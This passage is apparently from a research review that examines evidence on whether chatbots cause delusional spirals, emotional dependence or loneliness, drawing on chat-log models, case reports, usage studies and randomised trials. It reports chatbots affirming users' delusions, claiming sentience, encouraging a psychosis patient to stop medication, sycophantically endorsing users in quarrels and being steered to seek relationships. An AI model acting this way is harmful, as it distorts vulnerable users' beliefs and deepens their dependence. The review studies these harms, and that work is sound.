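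The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood, is 2988.49. The full model has three more parameters: the average strength of the chatbot's influence on users, how much that strength varies between users, and how quickly the influence decays. If these parameters didn't help explain the data, the statistic would exceed 16 only about once in a thousand times.

This is overwhelming evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but it doesn't show that their influence is large. The statistic grows with the amount of data, and the users sent about 181,000 messages. On average, the probability the full model assigned to what actually happened in each message was less than 1% higher than the reduced model's.

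The model also describes changes that happen much faster than escalation. Its longest half-life is about two and a half turns, and it resets every total to zero when a new conversation starts. But some of these users deliberately continued their spirals across conversations. One had the chatbot write a ritual message to restore its personality, then pasted that message into conversation after conversation. The model gives each person a single baseline for the whole record, so it can't represent someone who was more prone to delusional messages in June than in March.

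### Why prediction is weaker than causation

Statisticians say that one series of events "Granger-causes" another if it improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. The term is misleading, because one thing can help predict another without causing it, as a falling barometer does with rain. *The Dynamics of Delusion* acknowledges that its results are of this predictive kind and that something unobserved could explain them.

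A manic episode could plausibly make a chatbot's replies look influential when they are not. In a hypothetical log, a user becomes manic halfway through, and the chatbot has no effect on him. While he is well, 5% of his messages and 10% of the chatbot's are delusional. While he is manic, 40% of his messages are delusional, and so are 60% of the chatbot's, because he keeps raising grandiose subjects. After he sends an ordinary message, his next message is delusional 33% of the time if the chatbot's reply was delusional, and 13% of the time if the reply was ordinary. This gap arises only because delusional replies are more common while he is manic, when his own messages are also more often delusional.

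The researchers' model includes the user's earlier messages, but the weight it gives them halves every 2.4 turns. An unobserved manic episode lasting weeks would therefore probably make the chatbot's influence on the user look larger than it is. Nobody can say by how much without knowing when people were ill. Controlling for mania would raise the same problem as controlling for lost sleep, because the chatbot may have contributed to the mania.

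Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. Over the same week he told ChatGPT that he had "cracked the code", and it assured him that his brain was "finally unboxed". He kept messaging it until he was in the emergency department, where he refused an antipsychotic and cited the chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the likelier cause of the mania, although the chatbot may have delayed his treatment. The transcript alone could easily mislead a reader into blaming the chatbot for the mania, because delusional replies precede delusional messages throughout.

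Even when drugs aren't involved, it can be unclear whether the illness or the chatbot use began first. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before she arrived at hospital in a manic state, after a week without sleep. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder, and it's impossible to tell from the log whether the disorder was already developing when she sent her first message.

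### Reports from users and their families

Chat logs contain little about what happens away from the screen. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 written reports that the Human Line Project collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report.

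Raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The raters agreed only moderately about which reports described delusions (kappa = 0.52). Of all the reports, 57% described isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship, 21% hospital admission and 17% job loss. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

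Relatives and friends reported isolation in 84% of cases, compared with 31% in users' own accounts, and loss of insight in 60%, compared with 22%. Users were more likely to report that the chatbot had encouraged harm (21% compared with 1%), presumably because they had read the conversations. Some of the gap may arise because relatives write about more severe cases. Still, a questionnaire that only the user fills in could miss much of the harm.

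In the study, 32% of the reports mention a previous psychiatric diagnosis. This may understate how many of these people had one, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among users writing about themselves, the figure was 55%.

The median length of chatbot use was 12 months among the 64 people for whom it was known, and the median length of symptoms was four months among the 84 for whom that was known. Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April, so those changes may have contributed. But growing chatbot use could also explain the timing, as could the reporting form, which opened in August 2025 and would tend to attract people whose troubles were recent.

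In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people about how their chatbot use had changed. Many had started with practical tasks. One described the chatbot as a "resource tool" that eventually became a place for "emotional venting". Several came to believe the chatbot was alive or conscious, and some formed romantic attachments they had not sought. Some then acted on their beliefs by publicising their work, contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. One interviewee, quoted on a poster by the same team, felt that "the Tao was speaking directly to me" and had given them a job.

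The interviews give more direct evidence of change over time than the pooled frequencies do, but people who have come to see an experience as a delusional spiral may remember its beginning differently. The Stanford researchers could check many of these accounts against chat logs the interviewees had donated. However, the interviews, the logs and the 185 reports come partly from the same support group, and in some cases from the same people, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate samples would be.

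### Two cases with a known order of events

Doctors can record facts that are missing from a log, such as sleep, medication and when symptoms began. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, give a detailed sequence for the woman who believed that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot:

1. After 36 hours awake on call, she began using GPT-4o for everyday questions and to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself.
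2. During another sleepless night she pressed it for more. It warned that it could never replace him, but also listed traces he had left online and told her that she wasn't crazy.
3. Several hours later she entered hospital, agitated and deluded. She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after seven days.
4. Her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her prescribed stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate".
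5. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and returned to hospital for three days.

In the second episode, the same person became ill again largely without encouragement from the chatbot. She had lost sleep and taken a stimulant before both episodes, so these are plausible causes. The second episode doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first, because someone who has already had a delusion may need less encouragement to return to it. After reading her logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had helped the original delusion to form.

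*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the illness clearly came first. A 19-year-old man had improved little after six weeks of treatment for psychosis. By then he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, agreed with him on limits to his chatbot use and steered him towards an in-person support group. His delusions weakened over about three months.

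Noah can't have started this man's psychosis, but it probably slowed his recovery. The doctors changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the limits on the chatbot helped. A score for delusional messages could also miss the most harmful part of a log, which in this case was the advice about medication.

### What a comparison group would add

These studies include only people for whom something went wrong. Nobody knows how large a population of users the 19 logs or the 185 reports came from, so researchers can't calculate a rate of escalation from them. People who still believe what a chatbot told them are unlikely to come forward as victims, so the samples favour those who have regained some insight or whose families have noticed a problem.

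These logs also can't show which signs separate harmed users from unharmed ones. Chatbots repeatedly claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs, but we would need logs from unharmed users to know whether that is a useful warning sign. Suppose 20 of 100,000 users come to harm, and the sign appears in the logs of 19 of those 20. If it also appeared for 5% of the others, 4,999 unharmed users would show it, and only about 1 in 260 people with the sign would be harmed. If it appeared for 95% of the others, it would be useless for telling the groups apart.

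A matched comparison group would show how often the same warning signs appear in the logs of unharmed users. For each harmed user, researchers could find four unharmed users of similar age and psychiatric history who used the same chatbot in the same months. They could run the same classifier over both sets of logs, using only messages from before the harm began and from the same period for the matched users. Suppose the chatbot claimed sentience in 18 of 19 harmed users' logs (95%). If it also did so in 38 of 76 unharmed users' logs (50%), the sign would be worth watching. If it did so in 72 of the 76 (95%), the sign would not distinguish the two groups.

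The researchers would have to compare people who used the chatbot a similar amount, since heavy users have more opportunity for anything to happen in their chats. They could match people on use in the first few weeks rather than on total messages sent. If a chatbot's declarations of love lead people to write more, matching on the total would hide part of the harm, and matching on early use would avoid most of this problem.

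*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of psychiatric patients at Vanderbilt who had used chatbots. In the published version, 17 of the 28 patients who had apparently got worse were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with only 3 of the 17 who had used chatbots harmlessly. Without the second group, the study couldn't have shown that the proportion in the first was unusual. The groups didn't differ significantly in earlier hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts, but with so few patients, only large differences would have shown up. The researchers worked from doctors' notes and had no chat logs, so they couldn't compare what the chatbots had written to each group.

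Chatbot companies hold the logs of both harmed and unharmed users. Moore and colleagues want the companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that never led to a complaint. Adding a random sample of ordinary users' logs from the same months would make those records far more useful, because it would show how often the same signs appear in people who come to no harm.

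## Do ordinary users change as the months pass?

Comparing harmed users with ordinary ones requires knowing how ordinary users change. If most people's chats become longer and more personal during their first year, a user whose chats do the same is not necessarily in trouble.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, between April and September 2024. They wanted to start with each person's first conversation, but the records didn't mark it, so they treated anyone with no conversations between January and March as new. This group would also include people returning from a long break.

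Most people use a chatbot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. The researchers picked about 250 people who had been active on exactly one day, about 250 active on two days, and so on up to 49, plus a last group active on 50 days or more. Roughly half of the sample had used Copilot on at least 26 days. The researchers split each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. For the population as a whole, they drew about 1,000 conversations from each day, regardless of who had sent them.

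Individual users' habits changed little. The length of their sentences, which the researchers used as a measure of complexity, grew by 6% to 10%, and the share of tasks completed rose by 2% at most. The corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Some individual and population trends went in opposite directions. For example, messages per conversation rose by about half in the population but fell among people active on 11 to 25 days.

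The population changed because newcomers differed from earlier users. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who had used Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they first appeared. Later arrivals showed the same trends as the population. Heavy users also differed from light users from their earliest days, so they had not gradually learned to be heavy users.

The study is good evidence that people's tasks and style of writing are stable, but it didn't measure dependence or delusion. Someone who moves from discussing philosophy with a chatbot to believing that it is alive might keep the same labels. Averages would also hide a small group of users who were becoming dependent or delusional, as they could in the panels of YouTube viewers. If 0.15% of the sample had become dependent, that would be 18 people. The comparison also left out everything after a person's fiftieth active day,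 which a daily user reaches in seven weeks, but Micky Small had used ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half before Solara appeared. The data are also from 2024, before the changes to ChatGPT that some users blame for their delusional spirals.

### How an average can rise when nobody changes

The Copilot result is a composition effect, and the same thing could happen with worrying chats. In this invented example, a vulnerable group has a constant 5% chance of a worrying chat in any month, and everyone else has a constant 1% chance.

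| Group | Monthly rate of worrying chats | Share of users in January | Share of users in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 1% | 90% | 60% |
| Average for all users | | 1.4% | 2.6% |

January's average is 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%, and June's is 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 1% = 2.6%. The rate has nearly doubled, even though each user has the same risk as before. A newspaper could reasonably report that chatbot conversations are becoming more disturbing, but it would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot is making its users worse.

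A composition effect can also hide real harm. Suppose everyone's risk rises by a fifth, from 5% to 6% for vulnerable users and from 1% to 1.2% for the rest, while many vulnerable users leave and their share of users falls from 10% to 4%. The average risk is then 0.04 × 6% + 0.96 × 1.2%, which is still about 1.4%. This could easily happen if people tend to quit, or enter hospital, once things go badly wrong.

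Researchers can remove the effect of newcomers by including only people who were present in both months and comparing each person with their own earlier records. This still leaves out people who left, who may have been harmed most.

### Three hundred donated histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found much more change than the Copilot study did. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant requested a copy of their ChatGPT history under European data protection law and donated it. Everyone had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and the average history covered nearly two years. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the conversations and plotted the results by calendar month.

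| Monthly measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of each participant's topics | 1.0 (May 2024) | 1.7 (mid-2025) |
| Participants who disclosed personal data | 60–70% (early in the data) | Over 90% (after GPT-4o's release) |
| Participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once | About 40% (May 2024) | Nearly 70% (mid-2025) |
| Average share of a participant's exchanges that did so | 5.7% (May 2024) | 9.1% (mid-2025) |

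The diversity score rises as a person spreads their conversations over more topics. With the usual version of the formula, a score of 1.0 is equivalent to about three equally common topics, and 1.7 to between five and six. People also came to disclose a wider range of personal details.

These trends may partly reflect changes in who was using ChatGPT, because each month's figure averages whoever was active that month and the participants started at different times. People who joined in 2025 may have used it for everything from the first day, like the late arrivals at Copilot. The first three measures also tend to rise when people chat more, because someone with 60 conversations in a month has more opportunities to mention an illness than someone with ten. The last measure rose as well, and it largely avoids that problem because it is a share of exchanges. But GPT-4o's labels for the relationship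 between user and chatbot matched human judgement only 72% of the time.

Even a real rise in companion use would not necessarily be harmful. Role play made up 43% of companion conversations and mental health 24%. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone became distressed without ChatGPT or neglected other people. The sample also leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and stopped using it.

ChatGPT may have changed more than its users did. The share of its messages that used humanlike language, such as expressing feelings or referring to itself as "I", rose from about 30% to about 60%, mostly after mid-2024. Users wrote to it as if to a person in 20% to 30% of exchanges throughout, by a crude measure that counts words like "you" and "please". The share of conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from ChatGPT also rose, from about 11% to almost 50%, after GPT-4o's release in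 May 2024.

Karnam and colleagues could test these explanations with the data they already have. They could take everyone who was active in both early 2024 and early 2025, and compare equal numbers of conversations from each period. They could also align users' histories by how long each person had been using ChatGPT. The new model would be the more likely cause if long-standing and new users all changed in the summer of 2024. Growing familiarity would be more likely if people changed after their own sixth month of use, regardless of the date.

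OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Those figures come from aggregated data, and the same caution applies. If light users tend to quit, the people who remain after a year will be more active on average even if none of them has increased their use.

The Copilot users, by contrast, brought 10% to 30% fewer different tasks and subjects to the chatbot in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Perhaps people try many things in their first weeks, settle into a few, and branch out again when the product gains new abilities such as voice. Neither study can confirm this, because one is too short and the other doesn't separate a person's early months from their later ones.

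### Why WildChat is poor material

WildChat is a public collection of 4.7 million chatbot conversations, and researchers use it widely because companies rarely release logs. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a website in return for permission to share what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues point out that nearly 95% of its users have only one conversation, so researchers can look for change over time in only a small share of them. Of its 2.6 million users, 837 would have qualified for Karnam and colleagues' own study.

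WildChat identifies each user by a scrambled internet address. A person who changes networks is counted as a new user, so the record of one person's decline could be split between two apparent users. People who share a network can also be counted as one user. To limit this merging, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses linked to more than 161 conversations, along with those that appeared in too many places or languages. That is a sensible precaution, but it would also remove a lonely person who talked to the chatbot constantly.

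Hicke and Tomlinson found that much of WildChat's later traffic was large batches of identically worded prompts for jobs such as translation, rather than conversation, so they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. The remaining data was still unusual in how much of it involved programming, which made up 14.5% of conversations among WildChat's light users, compared with 5.1% among Copilot's. WildChat users also knew that others would read their messages, which probably discourages the confessions and love affairs that matter most here.

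### Claude conversations, one at a time

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers a far more typical set of conversations. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, classified 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning a conversation's potential to leave someone with false beliefs, or with moral judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

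| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

"Severe" covers fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions, so the 0.076% is not a count of delusional spirals. The ratings are also approximate. The model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. The filter also removed users who showed malicious intent, so we can't draw conclusions about harmful requests from the study.

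Risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounts for about 40% of Claude's use. A company that reported only its overall rate could therefore seem to become safer just because programmers made up a larger share of its users.

Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs got worse as they went on. This is weaker evidence of escalation than it sounds, because they looked only at conversations that reached at least a moderate level of risk, and any that started out harmless had to get worse to be included.

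To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each transcript separately and could not link conversations from the same user. In a sample of this size, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. These could come from 1,140 people who each had one such conversation, or from 200 people who had one almost every day that week. Only the second pattern would suggest lasting trouble, and even then researchers would need to know what those 200 people were like in November to tell whether they had changed.

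To look for a trend over a longer period, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic released new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, around then, but the rise continued gradually for months, so the release alone can't fully explain it. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

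The rise may have occurred because different people were giving feedback, or because users became more willing to reveal personal problems. Improvements to the chatbot alone could also produce it. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are worrying and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If a new model halves the complaints, the total falls to 800 and the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though there are still 50 worrying conversations. The researchers recognise this possibility and don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

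Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential. They did so even when they had apparently adopted a distorted belief, but they gave lower ratings when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. A company that waits for complaints will therefore probably miss many users whose beliefs are becoming distorted.

### What OpenAI's weekly shares measure

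OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives figures for users instead of conversations. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this is 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, compared with 560,000 who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

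A weekly share includes people whose trouble began months ago, so it isn't a rate of new cases. When the numbers are steady, the two have a simple relationship:

people affected in a given week = new cases per week × average number of weeks a case lasts

If 1.2 million people have an unhealthy attachment at any one time and attachments last a year on average, about 23,000 new cases begin each week. If they last four weeks, 300,000 do. In the first case, relatively few people become attached but they stay that way, so a company would do best to help them get out, whereas in the second, many more people go through a brief phase. The weekly share could also double without any increase in new cases if attachments started to last twice as long.

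People who stop using ChatGPT drop out of the figures. If a man is hospitalized with psychosis and loses access to his phone, he is no longer an active user, so the weekly share falls slightly, just as it would if he had recovered.

False alarms also matter because the condition is so rare. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some to find enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000 users, 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged each week would be false alarms.

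OpenAI also estimated that its latest model update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. That estimate measures ChatGPT's behavior, and OpenAI did not publish the share of affected users before and after the update. Comparing those shares, using the same classifier both times, would have been a useful first check on whether better replies lead to fewer affected users.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives no new figures for the share of users affected. It reports more than 900 million weekly users and announces a feature that will let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user seems to need support. Applying the earlier percentages to 900 million users would give 630,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with heightened attachment, but the increase over earlier counts would reflect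 only ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI had warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable because its methods would change.

### Chat histories linked to depression scores

Company figures rely on what people write to the chatbot. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) combined chat histories with a separate questionnaire. In spring 2026, 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada donated their ChatGPT histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and completed the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about depression symptoms over the previous two weeks. Among them, 195 people scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

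| Average share of a person's conversations | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Expressed loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Sought emotional support (in a subset weighted towards health topics) | 5.3% | 11.3% |

People with higher scores also had more months in which over 5% of their conversations were about mental health. Any one of these chats might look ordinary, and the repetition is visible only in the whole history. ChatGPT's replies to the two groups were not clearly different. In conversations about health or mental health, it recommended professional help in 16.9% of its replies to people with higher scores and 16.0% of its replies to the others. It was also not reliably more sycophantic towards people with higher scores after the researchers accounted for topic,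 model and other differences.

The differences between the groups are too small to identify individuals. The researchers' best program for predicting who scored 10 or more had an AUROC of 0.591, which means that, given one person from each group, it would rank the higher scorer first about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its standard setting, it found about 95 of the 195 people with higher scores and wrongly flagged about 184 others. Of the people it flagged, 34% had a high score, compared with 25% of the whole sample, so it was not much better than picking people at random. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such a program to screen people's private histories.

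The chat histories typically cover 13 active months and show how each person's conversations changed, but the study measured depression only once. It is therefore still cross-sectional, meaning that it compares different people at one point in time. Someone who scored 14 in spring 2026 might have been depressed for years or have become depressed the week before. The researchers repeated their main comparisons using only recent conversations, which better match a questionnaire about the previous two weeks. Over the last 90 days the gap was similar: mental health took up 6.5% of conversations in the higher-scoring group and 3.2% in the other. This makes it less likely that old conversations produced the result, but it doesn't show whether anyone's symptoms had improved or worsened.

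Depression may keep people awake and chatting late at night, or late-night chatting may reduce their sleep and worsen their mood. The table would look the same either way. If the same 766 people completed the questionnaire every month, researchers could check whether night-time chats usually increase before or after a person's score worsens.

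## Does chatbot use make people lonelier or more dependent?

Researchers can study how chatbots affect people by randomly assigning them to different chatbots, or by surveying the same people repeatedly to see whether chatbot use or loneliness increased first. Random assignment gives clearer evidence about cause, because the groups differ at the start only by chance. Repeated surveys can follow ordinary use for longer.

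### Nine versions of a month with ChatGPT

In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 participants to nine groups. The groups differed in whether they used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and in whether they discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The researchers asked everyone to chat with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day, and participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers then compared the groups' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

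*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects of the conditions people were assigned to, such as voice or text. In an earlier version, from March 2025, people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But that result depended on adjusting for how long people chatted, which undoes part of the randomisation. The engaging voice led people to chat for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, so someone who chatted for five minutes a day was a light user in the engaging voice group but a heavy user in the text group. The adjustment therefore compares people who may differ in other ways.

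In both versions, people who chatted for longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, whatever their group. Randomisation doesn't rule out other causes here, because participants chose how long to chat. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, but one participant in ten goes through a breakup in the second week. These people feel lonelier and chat for ten minutes a day instead of five because their evenings are empty. The heavier users will then be lonelier at the end. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but this wouldn't account for the later breakups.

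A trial could settle whether longer chats make people more dependent by asking a random half of its participants to chat for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty. The MIT and OpenAI trial includes a weak version of that test, since the engaging voice added nearly two minutes a day. The engaging-voice group did not become more dependent than the text group. But two minutes is a small difference, and the voice itself may have reduced dependence, hiding any effect of the extra time.

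The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier, because it had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

### A chatbot that tries to be a friend

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford varied how strongly a chatbot encourages a relationship with its user, which is closer to the main worry (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model towards a trait when added to its internal calculations. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B made it warm, chatty and inclined to claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.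 The team created five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version with those who had a relationship-avoiding one.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference |
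|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

The friendlier chatbots lost much of their appeal, but people still became more attached to them. The effects were strongest at a friendliness strength of +0.5 and weaker at +1, perhaps because participants found the most effusive version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so the effects may apply to ordinary products.

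The friendlier chatbots had no detectable effect on participants' mental health or loneliness. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, the interval was −0.02 to +0.10. These intervals rule out all but a small average effect over a month.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how individual participants changed over time. They found that 23% grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, and called this pattern a sign of "dependency formation". They estimated that a relationship-seeking chatbot produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also personal.

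The 23% is less alarming than it sounds, because it is below what chance would produce. In the same data, sadness rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence, but of a fairly mild sign. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and someone could count as a case without neglecting a friend.

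The researchers also gave people the option of spending extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% took it. This is a useful check because it measures what people did rather than what they reported. Overall, the rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, although it was highest for moderately friendly ones.

### One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

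Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated sycophancy, which neither trial did, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

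In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their behavior, or one that disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply, and sycophancy had about the same effect on their judgement.

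Only the chatbot's behavior differed between the groups, so this is strong evidence that agreement from a chatbot can change what people believe about their own conduct. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. It can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers only to participants' stated willingness to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues measured beliefs right after one conversation, so nobody knows whether the effect would build up over many conversations or fade within a day.

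### Preferring a chatbot to a person

A person could also become dependent by gradually turning to a chatbot instead of other people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Across two experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis, in general only people who had chosen the AI rated it above the human listeners. Its replies to those people were no more empathetic than its replies to others, as rated by another language model. Studies that recruit only willing users of AI companions may therefore overstate how much comfort other people would get from them.

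Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which they would choose next time. The earlier choices in this table are calculated from the group sizes.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the conversation | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise that people who had talked to an AI were much more likely to choose one again. But that group's choices barely changed overall. Most of the gap between the two groups arose because people who had talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again, which is encouraging for anyone trying to help a lonely person return to human company.

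The team also reanalysed the 28-day MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when their conversations turned personal. This is better evidence of a gradual change, though it also relies on what people say they would choose.

People who already have an AI companion may quickly transfer their feelings to a new one. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 users of Replika or Character.AI talk once a week to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1. In the first week, people rated it similarly to their own companion on many measures. The gap between the ratings widened in the second week on 16 of 22 measures, then narrowed from the third week on. For attachment, the gap was 0.30 points in the first week, 0.79 in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth.

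The convergence was weakest for expected distress at losing access, the measure most relevant to emotional dependence. This distress stayed about two-thirds of a point lower for the new chatbot in all four weeks. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and if those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, that would explain some of the convergence. Still, researchers who give a new chatbot to experienced users should measure their existing attachments first, or they may attribute to the new chatbot feelings that people already had.

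### Comparing people with themselves

Repeated surveys can separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. In this invented example, two people report how many social chats they have with a chatbot each week and how lonely they feel on a scale of 1 to 7. The surveys, or waves, are four months apart.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
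| Leila's chats | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Leila's loneliness | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sam's chats | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sam's loneliness | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Leila chats more than Sam and is lonelier, so a single survey would link chatbot use to loneliness. But when either of them chats more than usual, they are less lonely than usual in the next survey. Perhaps loneliness leads them to chat and chatting helps, or perhaps their loneliness passes by itself.

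To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can express every score as a difference from the person's own average and fit an equation such as this:

loneliness at the next wave = *a* × loneliness now + *b* × chatbot use now + error

The coefficient *a* measures how long loneliness lasts, and *b* shows whether unusually heavy chatbot use predicts more or less loneliness later. A matching equation with chatbot use as the outcome tests whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. Leila and Sam's scores can't separate *a* from *b* because their chats and loneliness always rise and fall together, but real data from many people usually can. With only a few waves of data, a person's average is uncertain, so researchers often use models that estimate it together with the other parameters.

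This approach removes the effect of anything constant about a person, such as a difficult childhood or a shy temperament, but not the effect of things that change, such as a bereavement between two survey waves. It can also miss effects that come and go between waves.

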